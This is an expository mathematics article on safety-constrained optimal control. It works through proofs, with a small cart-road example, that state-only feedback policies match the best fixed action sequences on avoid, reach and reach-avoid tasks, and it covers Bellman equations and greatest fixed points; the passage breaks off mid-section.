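# Feedback policies and fixed action sequences in safety-constrained control: when their best values are equal

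## Action sequences, feedback policies and the values they achieve

Control theory studies how to choose inputs, such as the steering of a car or the thrust of a drone, to make a system behave as its designer wants. An *action sequence*, also called open-loop control, is a list of actions fixed in advance and carried out without measuring the state. A *feedback policy*, or closed-loop control, is a rule that chooses each action after measuring the state. Engineers usually prefer feedback, and *An Introduction to Optimal Control and Recent Solution Strategies* (Grüne, 2025) lists the ability to react to perturbations among the reasons. If nothing perturbs the system and the model is exact, feedback has nothing to correct. The best policy may then do exactly as well as the best sequence, or the sequence may do better, depending on the task and on how much memory the policy is allowed.

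### A cart on a road

The simplest setting is a deterministic system with finitely many states and actions. A function f gives the next state from the current state and action, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. The state must contain everything about the system that affects what happens next. In one of Grüne's examples, a car on a straight road, the state contains both position and velocity, because position alone does not determine where the car will be a moment later.

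A simpler road is enough here. It has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and a cart that can go left, stay or go right. There is a wall to the left of cell 1, so going left there leaves the cart where it is. Cell 4 is an icy slope where the cart slides into cell 5 whatever the driver does. Cell 5 is a ditch that the cart can never leave.

An action sequence on this road is an infinite list of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. If the cart starts in cell 2 and every action is "right", it moves through cells 3 and 4 to cell 5 and stays there.

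A *state-only policy* is a function π that assigns one action to each state and uses no memory or clock. *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (2026) uses the standard name, deterministic stationary policy. With three actions and five cells, there are 3⁵ = 243 such policies but infinitely many action sequences. When the cart returns to a cell, a state-only policy must repeat the action it chose there before. Starting from cell 1, the sequence "right, left, stay, stay, …" moves the cart to cell 2, then back to cell 1, where it remains. No state-only policy can produce this trajectory, because the cart goes right on its first visit to cell 1 and stays on its second. Under any state-only policy, the cart returns to a previously visited cell within five steps and then repeats the same loop forever.

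A *memory policy* may also use the past, either in full or through a few recorded numbers. A step counter counts as memory here, so the feedback laws F(t, x) that Grüne uses for problems with a fixed end time are memory policies, because they depend on time as well as on the state. One can always add the recorded numbers to the state, and a state-only policy on the enlarged system is then a memory policy on the original one. *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) does this with two numbers, which for a task of reaching a goal safely are the best reward and the worst penalty met so far.

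### Scoring safety and arrival

Two functions of the state describe what the cart should do. The *safety margin* q is positive where the state is safe. The *target margin* r is positive where the state lies in the goal. Let q take the values 2, 3, 1, 2 and −1 in cells 1 to 5, so that only the ditch is unsafe, and let r take the values −3, −2, −1, 1 and 2, so that cells 4 and 5 form the goal. (One may picture a delivery zone that somebody has laid out badly.)

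The payoff of a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … depends on the task:

- Avoid: min over t of q(sₜ), the worst safety margin at any time.
- Reach: max over t of r(sₜ), the best target margin at any time.
- Reach-avoid: max over t of min{ r(sₜ), min over i ≤ t of q(sᵢ) }, the best target margin reached with safety kept until then.

In all three, a positive payoff means that the trajectory accomplishes the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, adds up rewards over time. These payoffs instead depend on extreme values along the trajectory, so a single visit to the ditch determines the avoid score, however well the cart behaves during the rest of the run.

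The trajectory 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, … shows how the payoffs differ. The ditch gives it an avoid payoff of −1 and a reach payoff of 2. To find the reach-avoid payoff, we score each time in turn and take the maximum. On arrival in cell 4, the target margin is 1 and the worst safety margin so far, from cell 3, is also 1, so the score is 1. One step later, the target margin has risen to 2 but the worst safety margin has dropped to −1, so the score is −1. The maximum is 1, so the cart succeeds at reach-avoid although it ends in the ditch. Safety violations after the moment of arrival do not lower the payoff. Sharpless and colleagues saw the same thing in a small grid world, where learned reach-avoid trajectories avoided the obstacle but could still finish in places from which a collision was inevitable.

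Two other payoffs combine objectives more strictly. *Reach-always-avoid* requires safety before and after arrival, and its payoff is min{ max over t of r(sₜ), min over t of q(sₜ) }. *Reach-reach* requires visiting two goals, with margins r₁ and r₂, in either order, and its payoff is min{ max over t of r₁(sₜ), max over t of r₂(sₜ) }.

### Why no policy beats the best sequence

For a given task and starting state s, the *sequence value* v(s) is the highest payoff that any action sequence achieves from s. The *policy value* V(s) is the highest payoff that any policy in a stated class achieves from s. The class is state-only policies unless a passage names another. The symbols v and V follow the appendix of Sharpless and colleagues. Both maxima exist in a finite system because every payoff above is one of the finitely many numbers q(s) or r(s). The sequence values on the road are as follows.

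| Cell | q | r | v for avoid | v for reach | v for reach-avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

Cell 4 has a safety margin of 2, but its avoid value is −1 because the slope leads to failure whatever actions are taken.

The inequality v(s) ≥ V(s) holds in every deterministic system, for every payoff that depends only on the trajectory. We can run any policy from s, record its actions, then return the cart to s and repeat those actions without observing the state. Since f is deterministic, the first action leads to the same next state as before, so the second action does too, and so on at every step. The two trajectories are therefore identical, and the recorded sequence achieves the same payoff as the policy.

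The argument holds only if the start is known, because the list is written for one start. The rule "go left in cell 3, stay in every other cell" produces the list "left, stay, stay, …" from cell 3 and "stay, stay, …" from cell 2. If the cart started in cell 2 but followed the list for cell 3, it would move to cell 1 and its avoid payoff would fall from 3 to 2.

The reverse inequality is just as easy to show for policies with enough memory. A policy that remembers the start and counts its steps can replay the best list for that start, so its value equals v(s). The remaining question is whether a policy with less memory, especially a state-only policy, can also attain v(s). The list "right, left, stay, …" shows that a state-only policy cannot copy every sequence, but it may still match the best payoff with a different sequence.

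### Two literatures with two definitions

The question matters because not everyone defines values in the same way. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the branch of control theory that computes from which states a system can stay safe or reach a goal, works mostly in continuous time and defines its values over control signals, which are functions of time. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use the same three payoffs as above, with the maxima and minima taken over a time interval, and define the value as the best case over all measurable control signals. In the usual procedure they describe, one computes this value, uses its sign to decide whether the task is possible from a given state, and only then introduces feedback, by building a closed-loop controller from the value.

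Reinforcement learning searches over policies from the start. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) defines the safety value of a stationary policy as the worst constraint violation along its trajectory, and the optimal safety value as the smallest such value over stationary policies. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) describes a learner that looks for a policy mapping states to actions, but defines a reachability value by optimising over an action signal. Terminology also obscures the difference. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) uses "control policies" to mean measurable functions from a time interval to the set of controls, which do not take the state as an input.

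Researchers nevertheless apply results about action sequences to feedback policies. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their signal-based value solves an equation of the kind that learning algorithms use, and they read reinforcement learning as a way of solving that equation from samples. Ganai and colleagues review a family of methods that learn a reachability value and a policy together. Applying results about one to the other is harmless if V(s) equals v(s). If V(s) is negative at a start where v(s) is positive, the task is possible from that start, but every state-only policy fails at it. The reachability value is still correct in that case, but anyone who reads it as a certificate for such a policy will be wrong.

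The papers also use different sign conventions. Both Li and colleagues and Ganai and colleagues use a function h that is positive at a violation, and El-Hajj and colleagues use a function g that is negative inside the target. Setting q = −h and r = −g and exchanging maxima with minima converts their formulas to the form used here. Boundary cases need some care because h is never negative for Ganai and colleagues, so a perfectly safe start has value zero rather than a positive value.

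### One start or every start

"Some policy does as well as the best sequence" can mean two things. Matching *start by start* means that for each state s, some policy, which may depend on s, achieves v(s) from s. In symbols, V(s) = v(s) for all s. Matching *from every start* means that a single policy achieves v(s) from every state s. This property is stronger than the first.

A policy that is optimal from one start can do badly from another. For the avoid task on the road, take the rule "stay in cell 2, go right everywhere else". From cell 2 it earns 3, the best possible. From cell 3, where staying put would earn 1, it sends the cart down the slope and earns −1. Running the policy from cell 2 doesn't reveal this, because the cart never visits cell 3. *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* (2026), which concerns the best order for teaching a set of skills, makes the same point about its planning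 problem, where a policy known to be optimal from one start can make arbitrary choices in states it doesn't reach from there.

On this road, choosing "stay" in cells 1, 2 and 3 is optimal for the avoid task from every start. In general, though, good policies for separate starts cannot always be merged into one, because two of them may pass through the same state and need different actions there. This happens in reach-always-avoid when the right move at a junction depends on whether the system has already been at the goal.

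Definitions differ in whether they require one policy to be optimal from every initial state. Grüne calls a feedback law optimal only if the controls it generates are optimal for each initial state, which is matching from every start. Li and colleagues define the optimal safety value by minimising over policies separately for each initial state, so their definition alone does not guarantee that a single policy achieves that value from every state. Training often has a different objective. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the goal in reachability is to find the largest set of states from which a system can stay safe indefinitely, whereas reinforcement learning maximises expected return over a user-specified distribution of starts. The resulting policy may do badly from safe but improbable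 starts, even if some policy is optimal from every start, because improbable starts contribute little to the expected return.

### The Bellman equation on a three-step path

Checking every sequence is impossible, but we can compute v one step at a time. For example, we can score the earlier path from cell 2 through 3 and 4 to 5 for the avoid task by working backward from the end. In the ditch, the worst margin is −1. From cell 4 it is the smaller of 2 and −1, from cell 3 the smaller of 1 and −1, and from cell 2 the smaller of 3 and −1, so it is −1 each time. At every cell, the payoff of a sequence is the smaller of the current margin and the payoff of the rest of the sequence from the next cell.

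Now let the driver choose. In cells 4 and 5 the choice makes no difference and the value stays at −1. In cell 3, going right leads to a cell worth −1, while going left leads to cell 2, where the cart can stay with a margin of 3 for ever. The driver goes left and earns the smaller of 1 and 3, which is 1. (Staying in cell 3 would also earn 1.) The same reasoning in any state gives the *Bellman equation* for the avoid task,

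v(s) = min{ q(s), max over a of v(f(s, a)) }.

Li and colleagues have this relation with the signs reversed. For reach-avoid, the target margin enters as an alternative to going on:

v(s) = min{ q(s), max{ r(s), max over a of v(f(s, a)) } }.

In cell 4 this gives min{ 2, max{ 1, −1 } } = 1, which means the driver counts the arrival and ignores the ditch. Dropping q from the equation gives the equation for the reach task.

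Such equations rest on the *principle of optimality*, which Richard Bellman formulated in 1957. Under this principle, whatever the first decision was, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state it led to. This holds when costs add up, as in Grüne's derivation, because any saving in the remainder is a saving in the total. With worst-case payoffs, the word "must" is too strong. From cell 1, the list "right, left, stay, stay, …" has an avoid payoff of 2, and no list does better because the cart begins in a cell with margin 2. Yet the remainder of that list, starting from cell 2, has a payoff of only 2, while staying there would give 3. The Bellman equation needs only the weaker fact that replacing the remainder with the best one available never lowers the payoff.

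*Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026) states Bellman's principle, that the optimal policies are exactly the greedy ones, as a property that a problem may or may not have. Here a *greedy policy* always moves to a next state of highest value. It is a state-only policy that we can read directly off the table of v, so it is the natural candidate for a policy that earns v(s) from every start. The Bellman equation alone does not prove that it earns this value. For staying safe, a short induction proves that it does. For reaching a goal, a greedy policy can fail, because a cart can move forever among states of equally high value and never arrive.

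## The proof for staying safe

On the avoid task, state-only policies do as well as action sequences in every deterministic system, so V(s) = v(s) for every state s. This result has two short proofs. Sharpless and colleagues show that a greedy policy is optimal from every starting state, provided that every state has a best action. The loop argument doesn't require best actions to exist, but it handles only one starting state at a time.

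The following system with four states illustrates both. C and D are resting places that the system can never leave.

| State | q | Possible next states | v for avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | B or C | 2 |
| B | 2 | A or D | 2 |
| C | −1 | C | −1 |
| D | 1 | D | 1 |

Alternating between A and B forever gives a worst margin of 2. No sequence from A does better, because the next state is B or C and neither has a margin above 2. From B, the payoff cannot exceed 2 because B's own margin is 2.

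### The greedy policy never loses value

Sharpless and colleagues prove the result for finitely many states and actions in Lemma 1 of their appendix. They let π be a greedy policy, with ties broken in any way. The main step is to show that v never decreases along the policy's trajectory. Let x be any state, and let x′ = f(x, π(x)) be the next state under π.

1. Because π is greedy, v(x′) is the maximum of v(f(x, a)) over all actions a.
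2. By the definition of v, this maximum is the highest worst margin we can obtain by choosing an action a, moving to f(x, a) and then choosing a sequence from there.
3. The trajectory from f(x, a) is the trajectory from x without its first state. We can therefore describe the same number as a worst margin at times 1, 2, 3, … for a system that starts in x.
4. Choosing a first action and then a sequence amounts to choosing one longer sequence. So v(x′) is the highest worst margin at times 1, 2, 3, … over all sequences from x.
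5. If we also count time 0, the margin q(x) joins the minimum, which can lower the result but cannot raise it. The result with time 0 included is v(x), so v(x′) ≥ v(x).

Now let s₀ = s, s₁, s₂, … be the trajectory of π from any start s. Applying the inequality at each step gives v(sₜ) ≥ v(s) for all t, and the proof ends with one line:

v(s) ≥ min over t of q(sₜ) ≥ min over t of v(sₜ) = v(s).

The first inequality holds because no policy beats the best sequence. The second holds because the payoff of every sequence from sₜ includes the margin q(sₜ), so v(sₜ) cannot exceed q(sₜ). The last equality holds because v never falls below its starting value. Both ends equal v(s), so the policy's payoff, which lies between them, also equals v(s). We chose π without reference to s, so it is optimal from every start. Therefore V(s) = v(s) for all s, which is Corollary 3 of the same appendix.

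In the example, the greedy policy goes from A to B, because 2 is more than −1, and from B to A, because 2 is more than 1. The value stays at 2 throughout. In other examples it can rise, as it does when the cart on the road with the icy slope moves from cell 3 to cell 2.

We need finiteness only to guarantee that the maxima exist. If there are infinitely many states and q is bounded, we can define v as a supremum, the least number that no payoff exceeds, and the five steps still hold. The policy exists as long as each state has an action with the highest v(f(s, a)), which is always true when there are finitely many actions.

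### Repeating a loop

The second proof starts from a given sequence and builds a policy that does at least as well. Suppose the cart starts in cell 2 and follows the sequence "left, right, right, right, …". It visits cells 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its payoff is −1. Cell 2 is the first cell it visits twice. A state-only policy that copies the sequence until the cart returns to cell 2 goes left in cell 2 and right in cell 1. The cart then alternates between these two cells forever, and its payoff is 2.

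The same argument works in general. Take any sequence a₀, a₁, a₂, … and its trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … from the start s. If the trajectory never returns to an earlier state, which can happen only in an infinite system, the rule π(sₜ) = aₜ is a state-only policy and reproduces the whole trajectory. Otherwise, let j be the first time the system returns to an earlier state, and let i be the time of the earlier visit, so sⱼ = sᵢ. The states s₀ to sⱼ₋₁ are all different, so the rule π(sₜ) = aₜ for t < j never assigns two actions to one state. In all other states, the policy can choose any action. Under this policy, the system follows the original trajectory until it returns to sᵢ and then repeats the loop from sᵢ to sⱼ₋₁ forever. It visits only states on the original trajectory, so its worst margin is at least as high.

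Every sequence therefore has a state-only policy that does at least as well from the same start, so V(s) ≥ v(s). This holds even if no best sequence exists. Suppose the start has margin 2 and the n-th of infinitely many actions leads to a state with margin 1 − 1/n, where the system stays. Then v(s) = 1, a supremum that no sequence attains. No action is greedy either, because the next one is always better. But for each n some state-only policy achieves 1 − 1/n, so V(s) = 1 as well.

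Repeating the loop works because staying safe doesn't require reaching a goal. In the reach-avoid task, the goal may lie outside the loop, so *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) removes loops from the trajectory instead.

The loop argument doesn't specify actions in unvisited states, so only the greedy proof yields a policy that is optimal from every start. If best actions don't exist, rounding the values still gives a nearly optimal policy. Suppose q is bounded, and let ε > 0 be small. For each state x, let c(x) be the largest multiple of ε such that some sequence from x keeps the margin at c(x) or above forever. Then c(x) is at least v(x) − ε. Let the policy take the first action of such a sequence. The rest of the sequence keeps the margin at c(x) or above from the next state, so c never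 falls along the policy's trajectory. This single state-only policy therefore comes within ε of v from every start.

The same step works when safety is a yes-or-no matter. Viability theory studies the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which a system can avoid failure forever. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) first describes a state in the kernel as one from which there is "at least one evolution of the system that never fails", but its formal definition requires a feedback controller that avoids failure from that state. In discrete time, the two descriptions give the same set of states. If some sequence of actions avoids failure from x, the rest of that sequence avoids failure from the next state, so x has an action that keeps the system in the kernel. A policy that takes such an action in each state of the kernel never fails. Massiani and colleagues search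 for the best controller among those that are safe from the whole kernel, and this policy shows that, at least in a finite system, such a controller exists.

### Other solutions of the Bellman equation

Both proofs concern the true value v. In practice, one usually looks for v by solving its Bellman equation,

w(s) = min{ q(s), max over a of w(f(s, a)) },

where w is an unknown table of values. With the true values of the four-state example, the equation at A reads min{ 3, max{ 2, −1 } } = 2, and at B it reads min{ 2, max{ 2, 1 } } = 2.

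If A and B instead have the value 1, with C still at −1 and D at 1, then at A we get min{ 3, max{ 1, −1 } } = 1, and at B we get min{ 2, max{ 1, 1 } } = 1. The equation holds in all four states, but the values of A and B are wrong. These two values depend on each other, so the equation requires only that they be equal, at least 1 (the value of the exit to D) and at most 2 (the margin of B).

The equation doesn't set a lower bound on the value at the exit, D, either. There it is w(D) = min{ 1, w(D) }, which any number up to 1 satisfies. Even a table with −100 in all four states is a solution. When the system can stay in a state forever, the equation defines that state's value in terms of itself, so values that are too low can also satisfy it.

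### Why every solution is cautious

None of these wrong tables exceeds the true value anywhere. To prove this in general, let w be any solution, assume that the best action exists in each state, and let π be greedy for w instead of v. The equation makes w(s) the smaller of two numbers, so it cannot exceed either of them:

- w(s) ≤ q(s),
- w(s) ≤ max over a of w(f(s, a)) = w(f(s, π(s))).

The second inequality implies that w never falls along the trajectory of π, and the first implies that the margin at each time is at least w at that time. So q(sₜ) ≥ w(sₜ) ≥ w(s₀) for all t, and the policy achieves at least w(s) from any start s. No policy achieves more than v(s), so w(s) ≤ v(s).

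The true value is therefore the greatest solution of the Bellman equation. Even if a table that solves the equation is wrong, a state with a positive entry is safe, because the table's greedy policy achieves at least that margin. The only possible error is to mark a safe state as unsafe. In the table that gives A and B the value 1, a greedy policy in B may go to A or D, since both have the value 1. If it goes to D, it achieves a margin of exactly 1 from both A and B. If it goes to A, it achieves 2, which is more than the table's value. The reach equation also has wrong solutions, but they are too high.

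The proof uses only the two inequalities, so it applies to every table with w(s) ≤ min{ q(s), max over a of w(f(s, a)) }, whether or not equality holds. Some methods for certifying learned controllers rely on this. The assumption about best actions is mainly a convenience. Without it, for any ε > 0, we can choose a first action that loses at most ε/2 of value, a second that loses at most ε/4, and so on. The total loss is at most ε, so the resulting sequence has value at least w(s) − ε. Since this is true for every ε > 0, the bound w(s) ≤ v(s) still holds.

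Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, prove a related theorem for labels instead of margins. Their systems are deterministic, with a continuous state space and finitely many actions, and each state-action pair is labelled 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. One solution of their Bellman equation labels every pair unsafe. They show that every other solution defines a set of states that the system cannot enter from outside but can stay in forever without failing, and that any policy that avoids the actions labelled unsafe keeps it there.

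If we call A, B and D safe and C unsafe, the yes-or-no version of the example has three solutions, whose safe sets are {A, B, D}, {A, B} and the empty set. The set {D} is missing because the system can move from B to D, which would make B safe too. Castellano and colleagues call the sets maximal, by which they mean that no outside state can reach them. The set {A, B} meets that condition but is smaller than the largest safe set.

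### Finding the greatest solution

Since the wrong solutions lie below v, a computation should start from above, with w₀ = q. Each update puts the current table into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. After k updates, the entry for s is the highest worst margin achievable from s over times 0 to k. Each further update includes one more time, so the entries can never rise. In the four-state example, the table starts as 3, 2, −1 and 1 and reaches the true values 2, 2, −1 and 1 after one update. A computation that starts from the table with A and B at 1 stays there.

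In a finite system this procedure always ends at v. Every entry is one of the finitely many margins, so the decreasing tables eventually stop changing, and the table at which they stop is a solution. This table is at or above v because w₀ = q is at or above v and each update preserves that order. No solution lies above v, so the table equals v.

Computer scientists know this as a *greatest fixed point*. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) gives the general form for sets. If G maps sets to sets, and A ⊆ B always implies G(A) ⊆ G(B), then the greatest fixed point of G contains every set Z with Z ⊆ G(Z). On a finite domain, one finds it by starting from the full set and applying G until the set stops changing. The condition Z ⊆ G(Z) is the counterpart of the inequality for w above. The pattern also holds in games with random moves, where *Value Iteration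 for Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) identifies the optimal probability of staying safe as the greatest fixed point of a modified Bellman update.

Stopping early is dangerous because the values in the unfinished tables are too high. *GenSys* (2021), a tool for computing controllers on infinite state spaces, starts with all states that are safe now and shrinks the set. After i rounds, the set contains exactly the states from which the controller can stay safe for at least i steps, and the tool returns an answer only if the set stops shrinking. With infinitely many actions, even the limit can be wrong. Suppose the first action sets a fuse of any finite length n, and the system fails when the fuse runs out. The controller can stay safe from the start state for any number of steps chosen in advance, so that state remains in the set after every round, even though failure is certain.

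Tabbara and colleagues bound the true value from below and above with two tables. They divide a continuous state space into cells and start the lower table from the lowest margin in each cell and the upper table from the highest. Since an action can lead from one cell to several others, the lower table uses the worst of those cells and the upper table uses the best. The final lower table satisfies a more pessimistic equation than the original, and the greedy argument shows that the table's policy keeps the margin at or above its value for the starting cell.

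They tested this on a simulated car that moves at constant speed, can only steer, and must avoid a round obstacle. With 120³ cells (about 1.7 million), the computation ended after 89 updates, and 973,616 cells had a positive lower value. They ran the policy for 1,000 steps from one random state in each of these cells, and the margin never dropped below the cell's lower value. The upper table certifies failure. If its entry for a cell is zero or less after k updates, every action sequence from that cell fails within k steps. Their simulations were consistent with this in all 464,032 cells to which it applied.

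Learning algorithms rarely start from an exact table of margins, so they need another way to exclude wrong solutions. The usual one is to change the equation. An update is a *contraction* if it shrinks the largest difference between any two tables by a fixed factor, which leaves room for only one solution. The avoid update is not a contraction, and *λ-Reachability* (2026), which concerns safety for humanoid robots, gives this as the reason why it is unsuitable as a direct learning target. The standard remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the form that Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, use, the equation becomes

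w(s) = (1 − γ) q(s) + γ min{ q(s), max over a of w(f(s, a)) }.

The discounted equation has exactly one solution, which tends to v as γ approaches 1. For γ below 1, however, the error is no longer on the cautious side. Substituting v into the right-hand side gives (1 − γ)q + γv, which is at least v because q is at least v. Further updates can't lower any value in the table, so the discounted solution is never below v and may be above it. In the four-state example, it gives A the value 3 − γ instead of 2.

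Discounting can change the sign of the value. For example, suppose a corridor of states with margin 3 leads, with no way out, to a ditch with margin −1. The true value is −1 all along the corridor, but the discounted value k steps before the ditch is 3 − 4γᵏ. Although failure is certain, the discounted value is positive three or more steps before the ditch with γ = 0.9, and 29 or more steps before it with γ = 0.99.

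Castellano and colleagues object to discounting because a set that is only approximately right may not be safe at all. They train a neural network on the undiscounted yes-or-no equation and give it some states that the designer knows to be safe. In their experiments with an inverted pendulum, this data helped keep the network from labelling every state unsafe. In the four-state example, the choice of known states matters. If we fix D as safe, B must be safe because it can reach D, and A must be safe because it can reach B, so only the largest safe set remains as a solution. If we fix A instead, the equation still allows D to be labelled unsafe.

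## The proof for reaching a goal, and why the greedy policy can fail

State-only policies also do as well as action sequences on the reach and reach-avoid tasks in every finite deterministic system. So V(s) = v(s) for every state s, and a single policy can achieve v(s) from every starting state. However, a greedy policy may not achieve it, because it can delay reaching the goal forever.

### Waiting forever

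*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) demonstrates this with two states, 0 and 1. The action is the number of the next state, so f(x, a) = a. State 1 is the goal and has a target margin of 1, while state 0 has a target margin of 0.

The reach value is 1 in both states, because the system can get to state 1 in one step from either. In state 0, both actions therefore lead to a next state of value 1, and a greedy policy can choose either. If it always chooses 0, the system never leaves state 0 and the payoff is 0. Memory doesn't help a greedy policy here, because the best achievable payoff after another wait is still 1, however long the system has already waited.

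Equality still holds, since the policy that always chooses 1 earns 1 from both states. The last step of the avoid proof fails, however, because it relied on q(sₜ) ≥ v(sₜ), whereas the inequality for reach is r(sₜ) ≤ v(sₜ). A high value therefore guarantees only that the system could still reach a good state.

The cart on the icy road can also wait forever. Its reach-avoid value is 1 in cells 1 to 4, so all three actions are greedy in cell 2. A policy that stays there earns −2.

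On the reach task in a finite system, a greedy policy can fail only because of ties between next states. Until it reaches the goal, a best path always moves to a next state of highest value. If there is only one such state, a greedy policy must move there too. Breaking ties in favour of progress towards the goal prevents the failure, and this can be done in several ways.

### Cutting loops out of a path

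For a single start, we can avoid the problem by removing loops from a good path. Suppose a sequence from s has a reach-avoid payoff of c, achieved at time T. If the trajectory is in the same state at times i and j, with i < j ≤ T, we delete the actions from time i to time j − 1. The remaining actions still take the system through the same states as before and end in sT, so the target margin on arrival is unchanged. The worst safety margin can't be lower, because the shorter path visits no new states.

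We repeat this until no state occurs twice before arrival. Taking the path's action at each state is then a state-only policy, and its payoff is at least c. For example, the list "left, right, right" takes the cart from cell 3 through cells 2 and 3 to cell 4, for a payoff of 1. Removing the loop leaves just "right", which also has a payoff of 1. If the original path was the best one, the shorter path has the same payoff, since no path from s has a payoff above v(s).

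This proves V(s) = v(s). It also shows that in a system with N states, some best path reaches the goal within N − 1 steps. However, like the loop argument for staying safe, this proof constructs a separate policy for each starting state.

### Taking the quickest best path

In Lemma 6 of their appendix, Sharpless and colleagues construct a single policy π for all starting states in the reach task. For each state s, let τ(s) be the fewest steps in which any action sequence from s reaches a target margin of v(s). The policy's action π(s) is the first action of one sequence that reaches this margin in τ(s) steps.

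Suppose τ(x) = n + 1, and let x′ be the next state under π.

1. The rest of the chosen sequence reaches a margin of v(x) from x′ in n steps, so v(x′) ≥ v(x) and, in fact, v(x′) = v(x). The value can't be higher at x′, because the system can go from x to x′ and then do whatever is best there.
2. It follows that τ(x′) is at most n.
3. It is also at least n. If the system could reach the same margin from x′ in fewer than n steps, it could do so from x in fewer than n + 1, which contradicts the choice of τ(x).

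So τ drops by one at each step while the value stays the same. When τ reaches 0, the system is in a state whose target margin equals the value at the initial state. The policy doesn't need to track time, because the number of steps left depends only on the current state.

The reach-avoid task is harder because the value can rise along a trajectory. Suppose a start state S has safety margin q = 1 and target margin r = 0, and leads to a state X with q = 3 and r = 1. From X, two steps lead through a state with q = 3 and r = 0 to a state Z with q = r = 3. The best payoff from S is 1, because S's own safety margin counts, and the system attains it after one step, at X. The best payoff from X is 3, which takes two steps. The number of steps needed to attain the best payoff has risen from one to two, so the induction fails.

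### Building the policy in layers

For reach-avoid, Sharpless and colleagues therefore order the states by value, in Lemma 2. They start with the states where stopping at once would earn the most, and work outward. In each round, every state without a value yet gets a provisional score,

min{ q(s), max{ r(s), highest value among the next states that already have one } }.

If no next state has a value yet, the score is min{ q(s), r(s) }. The states with the highest score in the round take that score as their value, and the policy sends each of them to the best next state that had a value before the round began. The procedure resembles Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths, which also fixes the values of the best states first.

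On the icy road, cell 4 gets its value in the first round, min{ 2, 1 } = 1. Cell 3 gets the value 1 in the second round because it leads to cell 4. Cell 2 gets the same value in the third round, and cell 1 in the fourth. Cell 5 comes last, with −1. Since the first four cells have equal values, the order of the rounds breaks the ties, and the policy goes right in cells 1, 2 and 3.

To see that the values are correct, suppose all earlier rounds assigned correct values, and let α be the highest score in the current round. If some state without a value were worth more than α, a path from it would reach the goal safely with a payoff above α. The end of this path must already have a value, because otherwise its own score would exceed α. So the path must step from a state y without a value to a state z with one. Both the safety margin of y and the value of z exceed α, so the score of y does too,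 which contradicts the choice of α.

The policy achieves these values because every move before arrival leads to a state from an earlier round, and this can't go on forever. Sharpless and colleagues state the lemma for the target margin they need for reach-always-avoid, but their proof works for any function r.

### Setting a timer

So and colleagues break ties with a deadline. They add a timer to the state that falls by one at each step, and an arrival counts only if the timer has not yet dropped below zero. Let vₙ(s) be the best reach-avoid payoff from s when the system has at most n steps to arrive. Then v₀(s) = min{ q(s), r(s) }, and

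vₙ₊₁(s) = min{ q(s), max{ r(s), max over a of vₙ(f(s, a)) } }.

(Their own formula requires safety only before the moment of arrival. Replacing r by min{ q, r } gives the version here.) On the icy road, the values are:

| Steps allowed | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

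The *witness time* of a trajectory is the first time at which it attains its payoff. The optimal witness time of a state is the smallest witness time among its best trajectories. In the table, it is the first row in which a cell's entry reaches its final value, so it is 3 for cell 1, 2 for cell 2, 1 for cell 3 and 0 for the other two. Witness times exist because So and colleagues assume that the margins take only finitely many values, even if there are infinitely many states. Without this assumption, the target margin could rise toward a limit along a trajectory without ever reaching it.

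Their policy sets the timer to the starting state's optimal witness time, then acts greedily with respect to the values with a deadline. In the two-state example, the timer for state 0 starts at 1. Choosing 0 leads to state 0 with no steps left, which is worth 0, while choosing 1 leads to the goal, which is worth 1. The two actions no longer tie, so the policy chooses 1 instead of waiting.

The timer is a form of memory, but So and colleagues show that the policy can do without it. A state-only policy can use the optimal witness time of its current state instead of counting down. To compute this policy, we fill in the table row by row and store a new action for a state only when its entry rises. Here cell 3 stores "right" in the row for one step, cell 2 in the row for two and cell 1 in the row for three. If we also replaced actions when the entry stayed the same, the waiting problem would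 return. With three steps allowed, staying in cell 2 for one step still leaves two steps to reach cell 4, so "stay" is as good as "right".

The two policies can behave differently. In the example with S, X and Z, the timer starts at 1 in S and runs out at X, where the system has already earned its payoff of 1. Under the state-only policy, the system reaches X, where the witness time is 2, and continues to Z. The payoff from S is also 1. In a similar case drawn by So and colleagues, the policy with a timer finishes in two steps, while the state-only policy takes four and ends at a higher target margin.

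Under the state-only policy, the witness time always reaches 0. At each step before then, either the value rises, or it stays the same and the witness time falls by one. In a finite system, the value can rise only finitely many times. When the witness time reaches 0, the current target margin and every safety margin along the way are at least the value at the start. This gives a second proof that one policy is optimal from every start on the reach-avoid task.

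### Wrong solutions are too high

Waiting also makes the Bellman equation ambiguous. For the reach task, the equation is

w(s) = max{ r(s), max over a of w(f(s, a)) }.

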